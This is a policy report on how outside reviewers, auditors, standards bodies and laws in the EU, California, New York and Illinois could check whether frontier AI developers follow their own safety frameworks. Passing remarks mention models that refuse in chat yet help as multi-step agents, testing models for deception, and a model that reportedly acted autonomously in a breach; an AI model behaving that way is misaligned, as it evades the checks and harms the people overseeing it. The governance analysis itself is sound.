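METR's staff also changed their minds during the work. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence may have persuaded them, but spending eleven weeks among people who already believed in the acceleration could also have made it easier to accept. An outsider could tell these explanations apart by reading the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

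Daily contact can help evaluators find problems that a more distant reviewer might miss. Employees are more likely to mention a skipped test to someone they know and trust than to a stranger, and an evaluator who stays for months can notice when a practice lapses after the first inspection. To reduce the risk to the evaluator's independence without giving up daily contact, a colleague who has never worked inside the company could read the same evidence and challenge the draft. The company would have to agree before the work began to give that colleague access to the confidential material.

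## Proposals for compliance reviews and audits

The evaluators inside Anthropic have so far studied risk, not whether the company follows its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues had already described a compliance review in May 2025, and Brundage and colleagues had proposed a broader audit of the whole company in January 2026. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an industry standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

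| | Compliance review | Frontier AI audit | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | The company's conduct | Its claims, systems and conduct | Its most capable models |
| Yardstick | Its own safety framework | Its own policies, the law and industry best practice | Tests that the body sets |
| Who does the work | A firm the company hires | An independent private auditor | The body, with government agencies and outside auditors |
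| After a bad result | The company delays a release only if it has promised to | The auditor recommends fixes, and the board sees the full report | At first the company decides, but later it could not release the model in the United States |

### Choosing a reviewer

Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm on five criteria.

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
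|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Every company in the S&P 500 used one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in 2017. These firms may not want to do compliance reviews of AI developers, because the market is small compared with their existing business and a mistake could hurt their reputation. AI audit firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI mostly examine products that other companies build on top of frontier models, and their clients rarely need as much security as a bank or a defence contractor.

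No kind of firm rates high on every criterion, so Homewood and colleagues suggest joint teams. A company could hire two firms separately, a consortium, or one firm that subcontracts to another. A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm would together have at least one high rating on each criterion. Combining ratings this way is fair for expertise, since one firm can supply what the other lacks, but a team can protect secrets only as well as its less secure firm does. METR, one of the evaluation firms they list, had two security near misses in 2026. The accounting firm could limit this risk by passing on only the records that require AI expertise to review.

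Homewood and colleagues discuss independence separately from the five criteria, as a cause of false results, because a reviewer that wants to keep a large client may pass a company that broke its framework. They advise companies to choose a reviewer that doesn't also sell them consulting or model evaluations. That advice would probably rule out Accenture as Anthropic's reviewer, because the two companies have invested jointly in evaluation. Google owns Mandiant, one of the security firms mentioned in the paper, so Mandiant could not independently review Google DeepMind.

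### What the reviewer may see

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four tiers. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the fictional developer Tarn Labs ran its biology test before a release.

Structural information, such as organisation charts, board minutes and statements signed by managers, describes how a company intends to govern itself. It could show the reviewer who was responsible for the test and that a manager says it took place. Procedural information, such as written instructions, request tickets and approval e-mails, would show that Tarn had a procedure for the test and that someone approved the result.

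Operational information comes from observing and interviewing staff, for example by sitting in on meetings or following a task from start to finish. A tester might explain that the team ran only half the questions because it was short of time. Technical information includes system logs, test results and access to the models. With these, the reviewer could see when the test ran and on which version of the model, and could rerun it.

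A reviewer who sees more tiers can be more confident in the findings, but the company spends more staff time and exposes more secrets. Some useful evidence, however, takes little staff time and exposes few secrets. Homewood and colleagues rate enquiries to outside parties as low in confidentiality. If Tarn claims that a university laboratory helped with the test, for example, the reviewer can ask the laboratory.

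### Publication, delays and timing

After a review, the company could disclose nothing, announce that the review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned corrections. If it discloses nothing, staff may speak more openly, but customers get no assurance. A bare announcement works like a security certificate, which companies advertise while showing the underlying report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Readers of a summary may suspect that the company left out the worst findings, so Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write it, as often happens in finance. The company could also give a government the detailed report and the public a summary.

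If the reviewer finds a breach, the company could carry on, or it could hold off on actions such as training, internally using or releasing a model until it complies, either in key areas or everywhere. Suppose Tarn skipped its biology test and published a report two days late. Under the strictest option, both lapses would hold up the next release. If Tarn had to comply only in key areas, and had named only testing as one, the late report would not hold up the release. Tarn should name its key areas before the review starts, because otherwise it could decide afterwards that whatever it failed was not important.

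Under the middle option, the company may also act only on the findings it agrees with. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company eager to release a model may make inadequate fixes. It would be safer for the reviewer to confirm that each fault is gone.

A company that chooses when to hold its reviews can pick a moment when it expects to pass. Fixed dates prevent this, but employees may behave better as the date approaches. If reviews are yearly, a fault that begins at a random point in the year will also go six months on average, and possibly almost twelve, before the next review. The alternative is to hold a review before each major release or after a serious incident. Any improvement in behaviour would then come when the risk is highest, but companies are likely to resist reviews that could delay a release, and faults could go unnoticed if there is a long gap between such events.

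### Three packages

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. The last row of the table adds what a reviewer might miss under each.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
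| Method | Grade the framework's text directly | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| Publication | Announcement that the review took place | Overall result in public, summary for key outsiders | Summary in public, detailed results for key outsiders |
| After a breach | No delay | Delay until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
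| Could miss | Anything that managers don't know or don't record | Faults that neither documents nor staff reveal | Faults outside the tested controls, later faults and careful concealment |

Anthropic's weapons filters did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, and the depth of a review could have determined whether it found the fault. A minimalist reviewer would have read the policy and managers' statements, and would almost certainly have missed it. A more ambitious reviewer could have interviewed staff, but staff who believed the filters were running would have said so. A comprehensive reviewer could have sent a harmless test message, designed to set off the filters, through each platform, which would have exposed the fault only if the reviewer's list included the contractors' platforms.

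Companies can mix the packages, though some choices depend on others. If reviewers see only organisation charts and minutes, they cannot test controls, and an evaluation firm adds little. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. The minimalist package gives the public very little information, because a company could make the same announcement after a clean review as after one that found serious breaches. Publishing the overall result would largely solve this without exposing technical secrets.

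### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and harms that arise as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. A compliance review, by contrast, covers only the risks that the company chose to include in its framework.

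The auditor would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known model while a riskier one is in use inside the company.
- Staff change the system after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out as an agent that works through many small steps.
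- Strong security around the public product hides weak protection of the model's weights.

To avoid such errors, the auditor would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Records of hardware use can reveal a large training run that the company has not mentioned. Evidence about governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a reassuring safety document deserves less trust if its author was under pressure to meet a launch date.

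### Where a company's own framework fits

The auditor would compare the company's practices with its own safety and security policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practice. Comparing the company's practices with its safety framework is an adherence review. An auditor could find that Tarn followed its framework exactly but fell short of best practice because the framework included no measures to prevent theft of the model.

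Brundage and colleagues want the other standards because an auditor has few claims to verify when a company promises little. Their example of a trivial claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system," which an auditor could confirm while learning almost nothing.

The wider scope could also obscure whether a company followed its own framework, because an auditor might conclude that the company's risk is low even though it broke several promises. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports state the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, but they do not ask for a separate conclusion for each standard the audit applies. Without that requirement, an audit may not cover adherence. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at their lowest assurance level, although it did not check adherence.

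### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor relies more on direct checks and less on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, some documents, key staff | Most of what the company says |
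| 2 (moderate) | Months at least, about $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| 3 (high) | Several years, several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, and any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
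| 4 (very high) | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of computing, unannounced inspections, findings of several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

Suppose Tarn skipped its biology test, but a manager signed a statement that staff had run it. A level 1 auditor would probably accept the statement. A level 2 auditor would ask for the logs and try to reproduce the result. One sample conclusion for this level, that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", is a finding about adherence. Forged logs might still deceive a level 2 auditor. A level 3 auditor would follow major release decisions as they happened, and level 4 is meant to catch a company that tampers with the monitoring itself.

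Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 2 is probably enough for most questions about adherence, because a developer that finds a rule inconvenient can usually amend it openly, which is much easier than forging records. METR's autumn 2026 assessment inside Anthropic had some features of level 2 but did not cover the company's practices as a whole.

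In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought that if investment came promptly, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

Auditors have difficulty confirming that they have seen everything relevant. A company could withhold a document, or an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Accounting for all of a company's computing would help. For example, a company with 10,000 AI chips would have 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its recorded jobs explained 6.9 million of these, the auditor would have to explain the other 300,000, which might be idle time and breakdowns or a secret training run that used about 417 chips all month. The auditor would also need proof that the recorded jobs did what the company said they did, and methods of providing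 such proof are not yet efficient enough for frontier models.

Developers also change their systems constantly, so an auditor at the higher levels would need automatic monitoring to detect changes such as a disabled filter. Companies are often most protective of the evidence that would convince outsiders. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, are a partial solution because they would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried another method, which uses secure hardware to keep both the model and the evaluator's test private, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

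Simpler measures could help in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal missing information, vetting auditors' backgrounds, and dividing the most sensitive material among several auditors.

### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

Hassabis took the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that makes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches for market manipulation and licenses securities professionals. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

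Hassabis proposes a body structured like FINRA, but it would mainly test models, whereas FINRA mainly polices how firms and people behave. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then work with federal agencies to test those models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It would also look for signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so developers could not train their models to pass them.

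Hassabis's plan covers developers' conduct mainly in a list of best practices that they would "be encouraged to adopt", such as strong internal cybersecurity, vetting of key staff and adequate funding for safety research. He does not propose that anyone check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all favoured bodies that set standards and certify compliance, but under Hassabis's plan the body would mostly certify compliance with its own tests.

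OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

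Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly working to set up a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would deal more directly with developers' conduct. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), SAFA would turn developers' voluntary safety and security commitments into specific standards, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for people who audit models and laboratories. The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself.

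An auditor who applied SAFA's standards would check a company against shared rules instead of its own framework. Tarn could not rewrite a shared rule the day before a release, and customers could compare companies more easily. But the founders would presumably have a large say in the standards, and a rule that three competitors can all accept may be weaker than the strictest of their own promises. Someone would still need to check whether companies kept any promises that went further than the standards.

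Without government oversight, SAFA would also lack an important part of the FINRA model. Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people, illustrates the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing came to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

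Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argues that outside evaluators in general cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). These include a duty to fix any faults found and a clear division of responsibilities.

### What finance and nuclear power had to build on

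Financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write. Listed companies must have their accounts audited, auditors need a licence, and executives and auditors can face legal penalties if the accounts mislead investors. Frontier AI has no comparable system. Brundage and colleagues note that there are no agreed criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI, and that the level of care a court would expect from a company deploying it is still unsettled. There is also no body that licenses AI auditors in the way FINRA licenses securities professionals.

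The lack of settled standards is less of a problem for an adherence review than for a general audit, because the reviewer checks the company against its own framework. But it makes results hard to compare across companies, since two developers could both pass after making very different promises.

Financial auditors often disappoint the public. Many people think an audit guarantees that a company has committed no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues hope that stating an assurance level in each report will help prevent the same misunderstanding in AI. That seems useful, though "level 1" could sound more reassuring to a customer than a plain statement that the auditor accepted most of what the company said.

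Nuclear plant operators review one another's plants through the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Homewood and colleagues note that the discussions and results are confidential, although a plant may announce that a review took place. Confidentiality may encourage candour, and the public has other protections because governments license nuclear plants and, in the United States, government inspectors work at them. If AI developers adopted confidential peer review without licensing and government inspectors, the public would have little assurance beyond an announcement that a review took place.

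Competition is another difference between AI developers and nuclear operators. An AI developer that reviewed a rival's adherence would see internal records, and Anthropic has already redacted most of METR's key evidence to keep it from competitors. Nuclear operators in different countries have less to fear from one another. They also have a strong shared interest in safety, because an accident at one plant can set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did. AI developers have been more willing to let rivals test their models, but such tests would not show whether a developer followed its framework. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems in 2025, and Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that leading American and Chinese developers let rivals test their models before release.

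### Who pays, and who audits the auditors

In finance, the company under audit usually pays the auditor, which can make the auditor reluctant to upset it. Brundage and colleagues describe how the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen could have lost both fees if its audit had been harsh. Andersen could also end up auditing work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act reduced some conflicts between auditing and consulting and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, but auditors still depended on their clients.

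AI auditors could depend on their clients even more, because there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees is typically considered a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten equal clients to stay within a 10% limit, or seven for a 15% limit. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index graded only nine developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit, or could take on other kinds of client.

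They also list other possible funding sources: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in sensitive sectors, or an industry-wide levy. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence about how well they work, but want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At level 3, they would already require the money to come from someone other than the company being audited.

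Insurers have good reason to want an accurate picture of losses they might have to cover. But some are moving to exclude AI-related harms from their policies, and an insurer may not care about a broken promise that never leads to a claim. A levy seems better suited than insurance to adherence reviews, provided that whoever runs the fund also chooses the reviewer, since a company could choose a lenient one. The levy need not raise much money. At the minimum estimate of $1 million each, yearly level 2 audits of the twelve companies that had frameworks in December 2025 would cost $12 million.

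Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, because changing who pays them would not ensure that they are competent. The programme would offer a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role. Academic researchers could also train, which would enlarge the pool of auditors who do not work for a developer.

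Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that would set standards for auditors and inspect their work. It could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. It could fine auditors who seriously broke the rules or take away their accreditation. It would be a private non-profit, so that it could pay enough to attract experts, but the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want a significant share of its board to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members.

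SAFA would take on part of this role by setting auditors' qualifications. But under the September plan, three of the companies those auditors examine would create SAFA, and no government would oversee it. An auditor who had just reported a breach at one of those companies might reasonably worry about qualifying again. To reduce that risk, SAFA could leave accreditation to a separate body whose board the developers do not control.

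## What laws, codes and government agreements require

In 2028, Illinois will become the first American state to require AI developers to hire an independent auditor to check, among other things, whether they follow their own safety frameworks. California already makes it illegal for a large developer to break its framework, and New York will soon do the same, but neither state requires an outside check. In the European Union, a code of practice calls for outside tests of models but lets each company assess its own adherence to its framework. The main US federal arrangements are voluntary.

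| Instrument and who it covers | Outside model evaluation | Adequacy review | Adherence review | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice: signatories with the most capable models | Required, with two exceptions | By the company itself | By the company itself | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
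| California's SB 53: large developers | Disclosure only | None | None, but breaking the framework is illegal | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's amended RAISE Act: large developers | Disclosure only | None | None, but breaking the framework will be illegal | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315: large developers | Disclosure only | None | Yearly, by an independent auditor | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
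| Federal executive order of June 2026: companies that opt in | By the government, before release | None | None | 2026 | None |
| White House accord: six companies | Possibly, depending on the auditor's task | None | Partial: an outside auditor checks internal controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce the severe risks they pose. A provider can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is optional, and Meta declined. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside checks.

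Under that chapter, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, they must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can do this work.

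The code also requires each signatory to assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The signatory must do this at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that something has seriously undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. The part of the assessment on adherence must list each departure from the framework since the last assessment, give the reasons, and set out any corrective measures.

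That is much more than the Seoul pledge requires, but the signatory carries out the assessment itself and decides how thorough to be, as Anthropic did in 2024. The main safeguard is that the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can request the records. If documents are not enough, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Those experts could expose a false claim about a filter, but they would not be appointed to find out who approved the model's release.

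Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking the AI Act. For a company with annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $300 million. A signatory that departs from the code is not automatically fined, because the fines are for breaking the Act, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complied with the Act.

### How California dropped the audit

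In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol. From January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill, including whether they followed the protocol. The auditor would have reported any noncompliance and assessed the company's internal controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

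Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach and did not treat publication as enough. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the California report's conclusion that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". The California report gives the tobacco industry as an example of companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

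A July 2025 draft of Senate Bill 53 would have brought back yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before passing the bill that September. On outside review, the final version requires only disclosure. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report stating how far third-party evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. These disclosures cover third parties who assess risk, so a developer need not say whether anyone outside the company checked that it followed its framework.

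### How SB 53 makes a voluntary promise enforceable

SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework legally binding, even without an auditor. A developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn Labs, is large enough to fall under the law and promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release. Nobody required Tarn to choose that test, but once the promise is in its published framework, Tarn breaks state law if it skips the test, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If Tarn's report on the model says that staff ran the test, Tarn also violates a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

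SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be, so every precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one does not. A company's lawyers might advise it to replace "we will test every model" with "we will conduct appropriate testing".

Companies can also put some promises outside SB 53's reach by leaving them out of the framework they publish under that law, which is the one they must follow. OpenAI now has both its Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework* written with California's law in mind. If a promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that breaking it does not violate SB 53. It still could not legally mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

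The ban on false statements exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also makes ambiguous wording useful to a company in a dispute such as OpenAI's with the Midas Project. The exemption would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, but to prove such a failure, the attorney general would first have to persuade a court that the stricter reading of the framework was right.

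Another difficulty is that a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. Tarn could relax a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new text three weeks later. A court might hold that the old rule still applied on Tuesday, but the attorney general would need Tarn's internal drafts and approvals to discover the possible violation.

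### What a regulator has to find alone

An adherence reviewer can pick a promise and ask the company for proof that it was kept, even without suspecting a violation. California's attorney general can also investigate and demand documents, but usually needs a reason to start, which is likely to come from one of four sources.

- **Incident reports.** Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A skipped test that leads to no incident does not appear in these reports.
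- **Employees.** SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, but they have to know about the breach, recognise it as one and be willing to come forward.
- **Public documents.** Watchdogs can compare a framework with what the company publishes about a model, as the Midas Project did. They cannot find a breach that the company left out of both.
- **The company itself.** Anthropic disclosed the gap in its weapons filters. A company that did not look for such a fault, or preferred not to mention it, would give the state nothing to follow up.

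Developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state could learn from these summaries that an assessment is missing, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

Regulators can learn much more from internal messages than from published frameworks and model reports. For example, Duball relates that The New York Times saw OpenAI emails from before the Hugging Face breach. According to the newspaper, staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and executives had pushed for faster testing, which then lacked suitable security checks.

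ARI warns that without third-party verification, SB 53 is likely to be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right, because the regulator would mostly learn of breaches that cause visible harm. It would probably miss those that happen to do no damage, even though the same careless release process may have produced both.

The maximum fine of $1 million does little to make up for a low chance of discovery. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 covers, takes in that much in less than 18 hours. If Tarn thought it had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine for skipping its test would be at most $100,000, and delaying a product by a week could easily cost more. Tarn might worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits, and fines for several violations could add up, but all of these also depend on somebody finding out.

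*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify what the companies say. SB 53 gives the state some means to do that, but it sets no schedule for comparing a developer's conduct with its framework, so verification depends largely on how much effort officials choose to make.

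Singer and colleagues identify the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will shape the law for years. It may be the most important of these choices for adherence. If California accepts a framework that promises only "appropriate testing", its attorney general will have little to enforce. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Better incident reports would help with breaches that lead to serious incidents, but not much with others.

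Among the report's contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Conrad Stosz works for the evaluator Transluce, and Michael Chen has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports. These ties give them useful experience, but evaluators such as Transluce would benefit from a stronger market for assessments.

California could act more like a reviewer without changing the law. Each year, officials could choose a few promises with deadlines from each framework and ask the developer for records showing whether it kept them. Most companies would probably answer, because refusing would look bad and might prompt a formal demand. Officials would need enough technical knowledge to recognise an evasive answer, and the state would pay for work that developers would pay for under an audit law.

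Only the attorney general may sue under SB 53, but private plaintiffs can cite it in other cases. In a class action over the Hugging Face breach, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. Duball reports that they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the plaintiffs may see records that no evaluator has seen. But they would be looking for evidence of their own losses, and a settlement could keep everything confidential.

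### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Like California's SB 53, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and it bans misleading statements about compliance. It does not require an audit. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The law does not protect whistleblowers, so New York's officials may be less likely than California's to hear about breaches that don't cause an incident.

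Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, presents the Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It also requires an auditor to check the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations, which include following the framework. The audit therefore includes what this report calls an adherence review, though the Act does not use that term.

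*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes how the audit will work. Large developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor checks compliance and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

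The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and, if not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Under that wording, an auditor who finds substantial compliance may not have to list smaller lapses. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024, for example, probably would not have changed the overall verdict, so an audit might never have mentioned it. Auditors could still list such lapses, which would give readers more information.

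The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has the usual incentive to please a client. The law firm Clark Hill says auditors must be free of financial conflicts, which presumably rules out other business ties but not the audit fee. It also says the state receives the redacted report, so officials may have to ask for the redacted passages.

An auditor could not fail Tarn just for having a weak framework. The Act requires a framework to cover certain topics, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but Tarn could cover all of them with modest promises.

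The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that day would have almost no conduct to examine. The public may have to wait until early 2029 for a report that covers a full year. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit beforehand so they can fix problems early. Developers would not have to publish the findings.

A developer that fails to hire an auditor can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs about $1 million or more, so the maximum fine in the first year might be no higher than the cost of the audit. A large developer would still be unlikely to refuse an audit openly, given the publicity. The more likely problem is a cheap audit that relies mostly on the company's word, which the auditing standards will have to prevent.

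### Voluntary testing by the federal government

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the federal government up to 30 days to review a frontier model before its public release, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick. This review is external model evaluation, but it doesn't cover whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The Next Web pointed out that companies in a hurry can opt out.

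The public could not see the rules for these reviews either. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework behind the order and objected to a confidential process. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result should be public.

### What the White House accord asks of an auditor

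The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September goes further by covering how the companies work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. A company's internal controls should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" should also assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should oversee all three layers and receive the auditors' reports.

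The outside auditor's task resembles part of an adherence review, but the auditor checks the controls that the accord calls for. A safety framework usually contains other promises, such as publishing a report by a certain date or getting the board's approval. Tarn's auditor could find that every control worked in a given month even if Tarn broke both of those promises that month.

On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

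The order of these steps limits what the first auditors can do. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply. The auditor could usefully spend that month pointing out vague or missing standards. But the auditors have no deadline, as Stan notes, so the board committees may well meet in January without any outside findings.

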